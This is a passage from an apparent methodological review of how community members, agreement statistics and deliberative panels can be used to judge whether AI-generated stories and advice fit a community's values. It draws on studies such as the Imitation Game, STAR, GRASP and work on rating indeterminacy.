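The marks also show that counting a story's correct details is not a sound way to score it. In the stories about Xichangana characters, representatives marked about 72% of the highlighted text as fitting the community, yet the average score was 24.5. For the Hausa stories, the figures were 85% and 57.4. Readers apparently gave a story little credit for correct details if it failed in other ways.

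The rubric measures cultural detail more than acceptance. A story with no recognisable details belongs at 0, even if nobody in the community would object to it. If a chatbot advised a Luo man to walk every day and eat less sugar, his relatives might find the advice acceptable, but it would score close to 0. Researchers who want to measure acceptance should ask raters directly whether people they know would object to the text, and to which part.

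Even a direct question has a weakness, because the rater has to guess what other people think. Most of the older Indonesians Hanum and colleagues interviewed would not have prioritized living with their children, but a rater who knew the accepted norm could reasonably have predicted the opposite. Ratings of acceptance are therefore most useful for avoiding offence and less useful for learning what members want.

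### Was this written by one of us?

Sociologists had a method for this question before chatbots became common. Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the Imitation Game, which they based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Their version tests whether an outsider can pass for a member. It has three roles:

- The judge belongs to the group and makes up questions that only a member should be able to answer well.
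- The non-pretender also belongs to the group and answers truthfully.
- The pretender does not belong to the group but answers as if they did.

The judge reads both sets of answers, says which came from the pretender, and gives a confidence from 1 to 4. A guess counts as right or wrong only if the confidence is 3 or 4, and otherwise as "don't know". The results produce two figures:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + don't know)

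pass rate = 1 − identification ratio

For example, if judges are right 50 times, wrong 20 times and unsure 30 times, the identification ratio is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.3 and the pass rate is 70%. A pass rate of 100% means that judges were wrong as often as they were right, as if they were guessing at random, not that every pretender fooled the judge.

Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, ran games about Christianity with students in seven European countries. Students who called themselves active Christians asked the questions and judged the answers, and non-religious students tried to pass as Christians. The pretenders' pass rates were above 90% in Palermo and Wrocław, and mostly between 50 and 75% in Cardiff, Helsinki, Budapest and Trondheim. In Rotterdam, the pass rate was 24% in 2012 and 17% a year later.

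Evans and colleagues explain that people can learn a group's way of talking without joining in what it does, an ability they call interactional expertise. In Italy and Poland, someone who never goes to Mass still hears about it from grandparents and neighbours. In Rotterdam, the researchers think they had recruited from an orthodox Protestant community that has its own schools, newspaper and political party, so other students rarely meet its members.

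The game therefore measures what outsiders know about a group, not whether they share its beliefs. The students in Palermo passed as Catholics without being believers. This would be a serious flaw in a test of faith, but it matters less for judging a text, because the daughter in San Antonio needs advice that makes sense in her family, whether or not the adviser is a believer.

How judges make up their minds matters. On the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed a political version of the Turing test, which he called an ideological Turing test. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room and pretend to be a liberal. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, would do the same among libertarians. Someone who passes can state the other side's views "as clearly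 and persuasively as their proponents".

*Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* describes such tests, which a blogger on religion and philosophy ran with Christians and atheists. One Catholic passed easily as an atheist because many of the atheist judges thought that no Christian would like a certain webcomic. In the same round, Christians imitated atheists much better than atheists imitated Christians, which the blogger blames on having set boring questions about atheism with answers that were easy to guess. Judges who look for surface signs will also be easy for a language model to fool. A reader in San Antonio who doesn't think about what the care-home reply recommends could believe that one of her neighbours wrote it because it mentions caldo de res or the evening rosary.

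Judges also must not know who wrote each text. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian reports that most readers found an attempt to argue like a liberal unconvincing, partly because everyone already knew the writer was a libertarian and partly because the writer had left out much of the aggressive rhetoric. The second reason suggests that readers were responding to tone as well as argument, so a good argument may differ in tone from an authentic one. The experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) gave participants incentives both to sound authentic and to argue well. An evaluator of AI text would need to score authenticity and argument quality separately.

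The Imitation Game could be adapted for language models quite easily. Members would write the questions, a generator and another member would answer them, and a different group of members would judge. An advantage of this design is that members can ask about whatever outsiders usually get wrong. But judges may recognise a machine's prose without noticing anything wrong with its values. To check for this, researchers could include human outsiders as pretenders. If the generator passed less often than the outsiders, researchers could have someone rewrite all the answers in a similar style and repeat the test. Rewriting would remove some of the voice by which members recognise each other, but it would show whether judges can identify the generator from content alone.

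A pass rate can also be high because community members differ widely in their views. Almost any answer could then come from one of them, so judges have little basis for rejecting one. The nurse's defence of nursing homes and her aunts' objections, for example, are both authentic. Although judges can rule out a text that no member would write, recognizing a text as authentic doesn't show that it represents most members' views.

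### Do members notice what outsiders miss?

All three questions are based on the assumption that members are better judges than other people. Some evidence supports this, although the measured differences are small.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) studied red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into breaking its developer's rules. In some conversations, they tried to get the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group, such as Black women. Most raters of these conversations belonged to the targeted group, but outsiders also rated some of the conversations.

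According to the text of the paper, in-group raters found that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for out-group raters. However, a table in the same paper gives 39% for the out-group. Neither figure fits the separate results for the two rules:

| Rule | Out-group raters | In-group raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |
| Both, according to the table | 39% | 45% |
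| Both, according to the text | 30% | 45% |

A combined rate has to lie between the rates it combines, so the out-group figure should be about 41%. The real gap is probably closer to 5 points than to 15. The gap was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Most conversations had only one kind of rater, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the conversations.

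The two groups' reasons for disagreeing are more informative than the size of the gap. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and they were more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as evidence that the model had followed the rules. An outsider reading the care-home reply might be reassured by a sentence about respecting family traditions, while a member would notice that the advice ignores those traditions.

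Weidinger and colleagues could show that members judge differently, but they had no correct answers against which to check whether members judge more accurately. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, used the writer's own answer as the correct one. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Each person chose the emotions that their own posts expressed from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people then guessed the writer's choices for each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

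Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if readers name all the author's emotions and no others. In-group readers scored 0.32 and out-group readers 0.28. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both groups did poorly. A majority vote of five language models scored 0.40.

Reading a stranger's emotions is a different task from judging whether advice fits a community's values. Age, gender and race are also weak evidence of a shared way of life. Two white women in their thirties may have little in common if one belongs to a strict church in rural Ohio and the other has never been inside a church. People who have sat through the same sermons and family arguments may understand each other much better than this study suggests. But the study does show that researchers can't assume raters are experts just because they belong to the right demographic group.

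Another reason to use members as raters applies even if they are no more accurate than outsiders. When a text claims to reflect a community's values, members of that community have a right to say whether it does. Outsiders might predict the nurse's reaction to the family-only reply quite well, but they can't object on her behalf. Weidinger and colleagues similarly argue that affected communities are a more legitimate source of judgments about offence against them.

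### Who gets to be a member?

Every study of this kind needs a rule for who counts as a member. Ochieng and colleagues required people to identify with the community, have lived experience of its region, and speak its language natively or regularly. Evans and colleagues let students decide for themselves whether they were active Christians, using criteria such as church attendance and the importance of religion in their daily life. On the advice of local organisers, they invited "active" Christians in some cities and "practicing" ones in others. The two terms don't describe quite the same people, since someone can go to Mass every Sunday out of habit.

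Researchers often rely on gatekeepers, such as local organisers, pastors, charity workers and community leaders, to find members. Ochieng and colleagues recruited through local collaborators, professional contacts and community networks. Gatekeepers are often indispensable because members might not be willing to talk to a stranger. But gatekeepers tend to suggest people they know and trust. The nurse's parish priest, for example, might well choose her aunts as raters. This can leave out members who have quarrelled with the leadership or who rarely turn up.

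The Rotterdam games show how strongly recruitment can affect a result. Evans and colleagues set out to study Christians in a secular country and, by their own account, ended up with orthodox Protestants, a group they hadn't known about. They treat this as a discovery, which it may be for sociology. But a company that used the same students to test a chatbot for Dutch Christians would have measured its fit with orthodox Protestants, and might have blamed the chatbot for a low score.

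Recruiting through online platforms avoids gatekeepers but doesn't reach everyone. Li and colleagues wanted to include Hispanic and non-binary people but found too few on their platform, and they also had trouble finding Asian participants aged 44 to 59. Weidinger and colleagues fell short of their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. A researcher looking for Mexican American caregivers over 50 would probably have the same difficulty, and the caregivers who did sign up might have more free time than most.

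Members who live abroad are harder to classify. Under Ochieng and colleagues' rule, a Kikuyu woman who grew up in Kiambu and now lives in London could qualify, but her London-born son might not. That seems right for a story set in central Kenya, since he may not know what a clinic there looks like. But if a chatbot is advising Kikuyu families in Britain, he may be the better judge. Similarly, the women Shrestha and colleagues interviewed in Norway's Pakistani Ahmadiyya community were dealing with Norwegian nursing homes and working hours, which a cousin in Lahore would not have faced. Researchers should choose raters who live where the text's readers live, even if people in the country of origin seem more authentic.

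People who have left a community know it from the inside but no longer share its commitments. One commenter on Caplan's Econlib post, a libertarian who used to be a socialist, expected to pass easily as a socialist but to have trouble "selling" the arguments without believing them. Another reader, an American Jew, claimed to be able to imitate a Christian far better than Christian friends could imitate a Jew, because minorities are surrounded by the majority's culture.

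The high pass rates in Palermo and Wrocław may also be partly due to former members. Evans and colleagues classed students as pretenders if they were not religious at the time, but many non-religious students in Italy and Poland were presumably raised Catholic. Their success would then partly reflect what they remember from a religious childhood, not only what outsiders pick up from their surroundings.

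Someone who has left a congregation can spot a false detail and predict what its members would object to. They can't say whether a text represents a member's view, because they no longer hold one. Their predictions may also be out of date, or biased by their reasons for leaving. But leaving former members out altogether would skew the ratings towards the people whom the community's values suit best, since those are the people who stay. It would be reasonable to use former members as additional raters and report their scores separately.

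Most communities in these studies had very few raters. Ochieng and colleagues had six for the Luo stories, four each for the Kikuyu and Xichangana, three for the Hausa and two for the AmaXhosa. Both AmaXhosa raters were women aged 25 to 29, and all three Hausa raters were women in their thirties. Nobody in the study was over 44, although the stories were about type 2 diabetes, which is more common in older people. The researchers acknowledge that their raters don't represent the full diversity of views in each community.

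A small group of raters can miss a view that many members hold. If 30% of a community hold a view and a researcher picks n raters at random, the chance that none of them holds it is 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% for two raters and 12% for six. The researcher would need 29 raters to be 95% sure of including someone who holds a view shared by 10% of members. Raters who recruit their friends will miss even more, because friends tend to agree.

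One person is also not enough to decide whether a text represents a view. If 10% of people hold a view, researchers would need about 100 raters to get ten who hold it. OvertonBench had 60 raters per question, enough to judge how well an answer represents common views but not rare ones.

Small groups are much better at finding mistakes than at showing what a community values. One AmaXhosa reader was enough to catch the dance presented as a food, which the reader called "not an error a human storyteller would make". If three knowledgeable people independently point out the same wrong food, a researcher has little need to ask a hundred more. But two women in their twenties can't establish what AmaXhosa people think a daughter owes her mother, however well they know the language and the food.

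## What should be done when members disagree?

Suppose five caregivers in San Antonio score the care-home reply 15, 20, 20, 70 and 75 out of 100. Their average is 40, which is at least 20 points from every caregiver's score. A researcher could report the average anyway, drop a rater, rewrite the rubric or report two scores. The right choice depends on why the caregivers disagree.

### Four causes of disagreement

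Researchers who collect labels for text usually settle disagreements by majority vote. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* that this throws away information, because people disagree systematically as well as at random. They cite earlier work that traces disagreement to unclear labels, ambiguous text and differences between raters. Carelessness is another cause, and each of the four causes needs its own remedy.

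A careless rater gives the same text different scores. Researchers can check for carelessness by including a few texts that the rater has already scored, or a text with an obvious answer. If a caregiver gives the care-home reply 70 one week and 20 the next, neither score means much. But disagreeing with everyone else is not a sign of carelessness. Someone who gives the same unusual score twice probably means it, and a researcher who drops everyone with unusual scores will lose minority views along with careless scores.

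An unclear rubric lets careful people score different things. One caregiver might give the care-home reply 75 for its caldo de res and boleros, while another gives it 15 for what it recommends. This disagreement appears across many texts, and the raters' written reasons refer to different features. Clarifying the rubric should reduce it, so a researcher can give half the raters the revised version and check whether they agree more than the others.

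Raters can also read the same text differently. The care-home reply tells the daughter to put her mother's name down now. One caregiver may take this as joining a waiting list just in case, and another as moving the mother out within weeks. The simplest check is to have raters, before scoring, write down what the reply tells the daughter to do. If their summaries differ, the researcher can add the missing detail to the text and collect new scores.

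If raters are consistent, score the same thing and agree on what the text recommends, they probably disagree because their values differ. The same raters then disagree in similar ways across texts. A caregiver who rejects the care-home reply, for example, will probably also reject other replies that put a career ahead of a parent. Davani and colleagues describe a study of aggression in gang-related tweets, in which raters from the communities that the tweets discussed drew on their own experience and often labeled tweets differently from graduate student researchers. A better rubric would not have removed that difference, and a majority vote among mostly outside raters would have hidden it.

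### Measuring agreement

The percentage of texts on which two raters agree is easy to calculate but misleading, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters who sort texts into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two members each accept 50 of 100 replies and give the same answer on 84. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.34 ÷ 0.50 = 0.68. If each instead accepts 90 replies and they still agree on 84, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.02 ÷ 0.18 = 0.11.

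Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if each rater scores only some of the texts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same text. The expected disagreement is what that average would be if the ratings were shuffled at random among the texts. Researchers can choose how to measure the difference. On a scale from 0 to 100 they usually square it, so a gap of 50 points counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 5.

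The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is also for numerical scores. For a single rater, it is:

ICC = variance between texts ÷ (variance between texts + error variance)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely scores spread. The variance between texts reflects real differences in how members as a whole would score them. The error variance reflects how much individual raters differ on the same text. Alpha computed with squared differences is usually close to the ICC.

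### When a low coefficient hides agreement

Ochieng and colleagues calculated ICCs for the members who scored their diabetes stories:

| Community | Average score | ICC, single rater | Raters | ICC, mean of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Luo | 65.6 | 0.63 | 6 | 0.91 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.66 |

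The Xichangana readers thought nearly all the stories were poor and disagreed mainly about how poor. The standard deviation of their scores was only 4.5 points, so the value of 0.33 need not mean that they were confused or careless.

When stories are similar in quality, the ICC is lower because they are harder to tell apart, even if the raters are equally precise. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the error variance is 41, which means a rater is typically about 6 points off. If the stories differ little, with a variance of 20, the ICC is 20 ÷ (20 + 41) = 0.33. If they range from poor to good, with a variance of 169, the ICC is 169 ÷ (169 + 41) = 0.80.

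Whether a low ICC matters depends on what the scores are used to decide. If four readers agree that the stories are poor, a publisher with a pass mark of 60 has enough reason to reject them. The same readers' scores are much less reliable for deciding which of the seven generators did least badly. Adding a few excellent stories by Xichangana authors could raise the ICC, but the readers would be no better at ranking the AI-generated ones, so researchers should report the typical gap between raters in points as well as the ICC.

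A high ICC can also mislead. The three Hausa raters agreed closely, but they were all women in their thirties, so their agreement is weak evidence of what older Hausa men would think.

### How unreliable ratings limit a judge's correlation

Disagreement among members also limits how well a model judge can appear to do. The members' average is partly the result of who happened to take part and how they felt that day, and no judge can predict that. Psychologists have a standard formula for the limit:

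highest expected correlation = √(reliability of members' average × reliability of judge's scores)

Averaging makes member ratings more reliable. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For four raters with an individual reliability of 0.33, the reliability of their average rating is 1.32 ÷ 1.99 = 0.66, which matches the Xichangana figure in the table. Even a perfectly consistent judge that knew what Xichangana readers think on average could therefore be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.66 = 0.81 with these four readers' average. For the Hausa stories, the ceiling is 0.96.

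The best of the five model judges had a correlation of 0.51 with the Xichangana readers. Dividing by 0.81 gives 0.63, an estimate of its correlation with the average of a very large group of similar readers. The readers' disagreement therefore explains only part of the judge's poor result, and it can't explain why the judges scored these stories about 40 points too high on average.

The ceiling is approximate and may be somewhat too low, because the ICC that Ochieng and colleagues used counts constant differences in strictness between raters as error. These differences don't affect a correlation if the same people rate every story. With only 40 stories per community, a judge could also exceed the ceiling by luck.

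An inconsistent judge, however, lowers the highest correlation we can expect between its ratings and the readers'. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how inconsistent model judges are with themselves on several text-generation tasks. If a judge's reliability were 0.80, the highest expected correlation with the Xichangana readers would fall to √(0.66 × 0.80) = 0.73.

More raters raise the ceiling, and the average of 19 raters like the Xichangana readers would have a reliability of 0.90. But these formulas count every difference between raters as error, including differences in values. If half a community puts family care first and the other half the caregiver's health, adding raters only gives a more precise average of two opposing views. A judge could then come close to the ceiling by predicting a score that hardly anyone would give.

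### Does a group label explain the ratings?

If values differ by age or religion, people of the same age or religion should agree with each other more than with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a test for this. They use Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within a group, and a related coefficient to measure agreement between the group's members and other people. They then calculate

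group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with people outside it

An index of 1 means the label makes no difference. Members agree more with each other than with outsiders when the index is above 1, and more with outsiders when it is below 1.

Small groups can get a high or low index by luck. To check for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving each rater's ratings unchanged, and recalculate the index each time. If the shuffled profiles rarely produce an index as extreme as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation.

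When the test was applied to safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 104 people in the United States, neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. Combining race and gender gave an index of 1.26 for White men, 0.75 for White women and 0.54 for Asian women. An index below 1 means that a group's members agreed more with other people than with one another, so "Asian women" was a particularly poor label for a shared view. Only the result for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested.

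When about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated offensive comments, region mattered more. The index was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, but for India and its neighbours it was only 1.04, which was not significant. Researchers therefore have to find out which labels matter for each task.

A group can have a high index even when its members agree on little. The White men's alpha was only 0.22, and Sub-Saharan Africa's was 0.14. The index also doesn't show why groups differ. Older caregivers in San Antonio might agree with each other because they share a view of family duty, or because they all read an unclear rubric the same way.

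Even a real difference between groups may do little to help predict what one person thinks. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group labels help. They used 111,780 ratings of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 people in the United States.

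Orlikowski and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict each person's ratings:

- The basic model had a separate output layer for each person and learned only from individual ratings.
- The demographic model added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.
- The control model had the same added layers, but the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

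The demographic model did no better than the other two. For women, for example, the basic model scored 62.23 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, the demographic model 62.25 and the random control 62.41. No difference between the models was statistically significant for any group.

This doesn't show that all groups think alike. Everyone in the study had rated at least 20 comments, so the models could already learn each person's views from their ratings, and a demographic label added nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested only one attribute at a time. Being an observant Catholic may well predict someone's view of elder care better than gender predicts their view of toxic comments. But if a researcher has the San Antonio nurse's ratings of 20 replies about caregiving, those ratings are a better guide to her views than her ethnicity.

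Researchers can also group people by how they rate. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate how often each pair of raters agrees on the texts both have rated, then group those who tend to agree into clusters. For example, they divided 11 raters of Nigerian Pidgin posts into clusters of five, three and three. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, clustering raters this way generally gave better predictions than using majority labels or modelling each rater separately.

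Belay and colleagues measured success against the majority label, so their results don't show that the clusters preserve minority views. Their method also sets the number of clusters in advance, so it would produce that many even if raters differed only by chance. Like the groups in OvertonBench, the clusters still need to be tested on new ratings.

### Do countries judge the same behaviour differently?

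Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people from 12 countries, five from each, to judge chatbot behaviour. Each person labelled 31 short exchanges, giving 1,860 labels. The exchanges tested 11 questions about where to draw the line, such as whether a chatbot endorses a delusion by helping with a practical task based on it.

One exchange concerned *usog*, a Filipino folk belief that a stranger's attention can make a child ill. The chatbot rejected this explanation and suggested medical causes, but agreed to record the stranger's visit alongside the child's symptoms. Raters had to decide whether the chatbot had reinforced the belief, partly reinforced it or not reinforced it.

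Only one of the 11 questions received the same majority label in every country. For example, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others when an exchange involved a stereotype.

This is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Suppose 70% of people in every country would say that a chatbot had misbehaved, and researchers ask five people in each. Even though opinion is the same everywhere, a majority of the five would say so in all 12 countries only about 12% of the time. Ayad and colleagues had about three exchanges per question, which makes their majorities more stable, but five people are still very few. A language model also adapted the exchanges to each country, so raters were not all judging the same text, and some of the differences may come from the wording.

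The study supports the idea that disagreement among raters limits how closely a judge can match them. All four model judges agreed most with the majority in countries where the raters agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria.

### Choosing how to combine ratings

After dealing with careless raters, unclear rubrics and misreadings, a researcher still has to decide how to combine ratings from people with different values. Suppose ten San Antonio members rate two replies from 1 (does not reflect our values) to 5 (fully reflects them). Seven have cared for a parent at home, and three have moved a parent into a nursing home.

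The family-only reply gets four 5s and three 4s from the home caregivers and three 1s from the others. A shared-care reply, which keeps the mother at home with a paid carer three days a week, gets three 4s and four 3s from the home caregivers and two 4s and one 3 from the others.

| Rule | Family-only reply | Shared-care reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (4 or 5 counts as a yes) | 7 of 10, passes | 5 of 10, fails |
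| Mean | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Full distribution | three 1s, three 4s, four 5s | five 3s, five 4s |
| Average of the worst-off subgroup | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Majority vote favours the family-only reply. This is reasonable if the target is the majority view, but it hides that three people gave the reply the lowest possible rating. Davani and colleagues point out another problem when different people rate different texts. Two replies with the same advice could get opposite labels because one went mostly to home caregivers and the other mostly to families who had used a nursing home.

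Two replies can have the same mean rating even if one divides the community and the other leaves everyone lukewarm. The full distribution of ratings shows this difference and is the natural choice if the goal is to capture the range of views. However, someone still has to decide which reply to use, because the distribution doesn't rank them.

Judging each reply by the average rating from its worst-off subgroup strongly favours the shared-care reply. This rule makes sense for advice that will go to every family, especially if a bad reply could hurt people in the minority. But it depends on who defines the subgroups, and it is unreliable when they are small. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, the average of three ratings is typically off by about 0.6 points. With ten such subgroups that are all equally satisfied, the lowest average will be nearly 0.9 points too low, on average,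 by chance.

Researchers should choose the rule before they see the scores, based on what they want to measure, and publish the individual ratings so that others can apply a different rule. Individual ratings can also be useful for training models. Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each rater's labels separately. On seven tasks, these models predicted the majority label as well as or better than models trained directly on it. The spread of their predictions was also a better indicator of where people disagreed.

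### Why a single correct label can select the wrong judge

To choose a model judge, researchers often ask human raters for one answer each per text, treat the most common answer as correct and pick the judge that matches it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this can go wrong when a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the text lacks context or the rubric doesn't fully define what raters should look for.

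Suppose members say whether each of 100 replies is disrespectful to elders. Sixty are clear. For the other 40, members think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, but if they have to choose, they give the reply the benefit of the doubt and answer "no".

Two model judges get all the clear cases right. For the other 40 replies, Judge A also considers both answers reasonable, but answers "yes" when it has to choose. Judge B misses the problem in these replies and answers "no". The researcher chooses Judge B because it matches the members on all 100 replies, while Judge A matches them on only 60. But a publisher might want to hold back any reply that members could reasonably find disrespectful. Judge A would catch all 40 borderline replies that Judge B would let through.

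Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters can give only one answer, their ratings can't show how many of them consider both answers reasonable. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help. Researchers can solve the problem by adding an option such as "both are reasonable", with instructions on when to use it. They can also ask people and model judges to mark every answer they consider reasonable, then compare how often they mark each one.

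Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. In the worst case, judges chosen with single answers performed 31% worse than judges chosen with multiple answers. Whether a text reflects a community's values is at least as open to interpretation as whether it is toxic, so researchers who validate judges of cultural fit should expect the same problem.

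Letting members choose more than one answer also helps identify the cause of a disagreement. If the nurse marks both "reflects our values" and "does not reflect our values", the text or the rubric is probably unclear. If she marks only one and her aunt marks only the other, the two women disagree.

Guerdan and colleagues' method is for questions with a fixed set of answers, but researchers could adapt it to a scale from 0 to 100 by asking raters for the lowest and highest scores they consider reasonable. Two of the caregivers who scored the care-home reply gave it 20 and 70. If their ranges were 10 to 30 and 60 to 85, they would really disagree. If both said 15 to 80, most of the 50-point gap would come from having to pick one number.

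## What does a deliberative panel add?

Suppose two San Antonio caregivers give the care-home reply 20 and 70 out of 100, and neither would accept a score near the other's. The scores alone show only that they disagree. A deliberative panel gives researchers a way to find out why, and whether either caregiver would think differently after hearing the other out.

### How a panel works

Researchers have run panels in several ways. A procedure that combines the most useful features has six steps:

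1. Researchers select members who differ in ways that matter for the topic, such as people who care for a parent at home and people who have used a nursing home.
2. Each member scores every text alone and writes down a reason.
3. Researchers pick the texts on which the scores differ most, and a moderator leads a discussion of them.
4. Someone records the reasons members give, including those that persuade nobody.
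5. Each member scores the texts again in private.
6. Researchers report both sets of scores, the reasons, and the texts that members still dispute.

If the panel gave only a joint score at the end, nobody could tell whether the caregiver whose first score was 70 had changed her mind or just given in.

Discussion is slow, so researchers have to choose which texts to discuss. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had raters mark the whole range of ratings they would accept for an item. Raters probably need more context when their ranges are wide, and discussion may help when the ranges are narrow and far apart.

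Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, rated for toxicity. Small groups discussed disputed items and wrote guidelines for similar cases. The researchers then gave these guidelines to raters. On the most disputed tenth of items, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Adding context to every item, including unambiguous ones, slightly increased disagreement.

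The method of choosing items is sensible, but the benefit of discussion is uncertain. A tenth of 50 items is only five. Items that look unusually disputed in one round tend to look less disputed in the next, even if nothing happens in between. Raters can also follow a guideline without being persuaded by it.

### What members explained in the African focus groups

Ochieng and colleagues held 15 online focus groups after members had scored the AI-generated diabetes stories alone. Each of the five communities had three sessions:

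- The first covered stories on which members broadly agreed, which helped them find a shared vocabulary for what makes a story fit.
- The second covered disputed stories. Members explained expectations they had taken for granted and how much weight they gave to different details.
- The third covered the whole set. Members picked out the strongest and weakest stories, and separated those that made meaningful use of cultural details from those that used them as decoration.

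The researchers asked whether a story could realistically happen in the community and whether people there would recognise themselves in it. They also asked what was missing, and whether foods or phrases felt natural in the story.

These discussions produced explanations that scores alone could not. While scoring, members could highlight only what was in a story, but in discussion they could also say what they had expected to find but hadn't. Ochieng and colleagues used such comments to identify omission as a separate fault.

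The explanations also help developers fix problems. A low average is enough for a publisher to reject the Xichangana stories, but a developer needs to know what to change, such as the Brazilian-sounding Portuguese.

Five of the researchers then met five times to sort examples from the discussions. Besides the eight faults, they identified five kinds of cultural detail that members looked at:

- explicit references, such as names and foods
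- ways of doing things, such as cooking or seeking care
- whether a detail suits the situation
- places and living conditions
- language, including dialect and forms of address

A developer could use these lists to write a better rubric. However, the researchers asked several questions about what felt wrong or missing, so members would probably have found faults even in good stories. The lists show what kinds of fault occur, but not how common or serious they are.

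There is very little direct evidence about panels that score model-written text. These sessions come closest, but the groups were very small. The study's averages and agreement figures come from the individual scoring, so they can't show whether discussion changed members' scores or made them a better measure of the community's values. The other evidence on panels concerns images, simpler labelling tasks and politics.

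### How discussion changes what members judge

In the Street Review project, residents of Montréal judged photographs of city streets. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that 12 people in three focus groups first rated the photographs alone, then discussed them and gave each street a group score. The criteria were accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity, and came from interviews with 28 residents.

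In several cases, discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice different details or revise their ratings, and the group scores weren't simply averages of the individual ones. The evidence is descriptive, so it doesn't establish how large or common these changes were.

Mushkani argues that the two kinds of score justify different uses. Individual ratings show how residents differ. Group judgments come with reasons and a record of any remaining disagreement, which can help a city decide whether people agree enough on a criterion to use it as a benchmark. They can also show that a criterion is hard to judge from the material. For example, a photograph of a street seldom shows whether people get harassed there.

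A company that wants to know how San Antonio caregivers will react to the care-home reply should therefore look at individual ratings. If it wants to add "respects the family's duty to care" to a rubric, it should first have a panel discuss what that means. Members may disagree about whether hiring a carer fulfils the duty or evades it.

Qadri and colleagues go further and argue that communities should help decide what to measure. Their South Asian participants wrote the prompts for AI-generated images and commented on the results privately before joining four-hour workshops. The researchers left it to participants to define a "good" representation.

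Participants considered whether objects were correct, whether anything was missing, whether details were specific to their own subculture, whether everything in the image belonged together, and what the image implied. Only the first is easy to check against facts. For example, a Pakistani participant objected that every man in a set of images had a beard, which suggests a stereotype even though it isn't incorrect to show a Pakistani man with a beard.

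The workshops also revealed two kinds of disagreement. Some disagreements came from gaps in knowledge. One participant described ten days of Nauroz celebrations in Skardu, in northern Pakistan, while another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Others were about what images should show. One participant said that pictures of Pakistani women should represent the culture and not a small minority, and another replied that one picture in four could show "a woman from a modern society". More information about Pakistan would settle the first kind but not the second.

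Both Street Review and the South Asian workshops concern images, and Qadri and colleagues leave open how their approach should change for text. Advice may need even more discussion than images, because readers have to work out what it recommends before they can judge it. But workshops take a lot of time, and their conclusions may not apply to other communities.

### When can discussion settle a disagreement?

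Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussions of short texts. They recruited 316 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others had a more objective task, deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

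After labelling the texts alone, people joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. They discussed each disputed text under pseudonyms in an online chat. Each person then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

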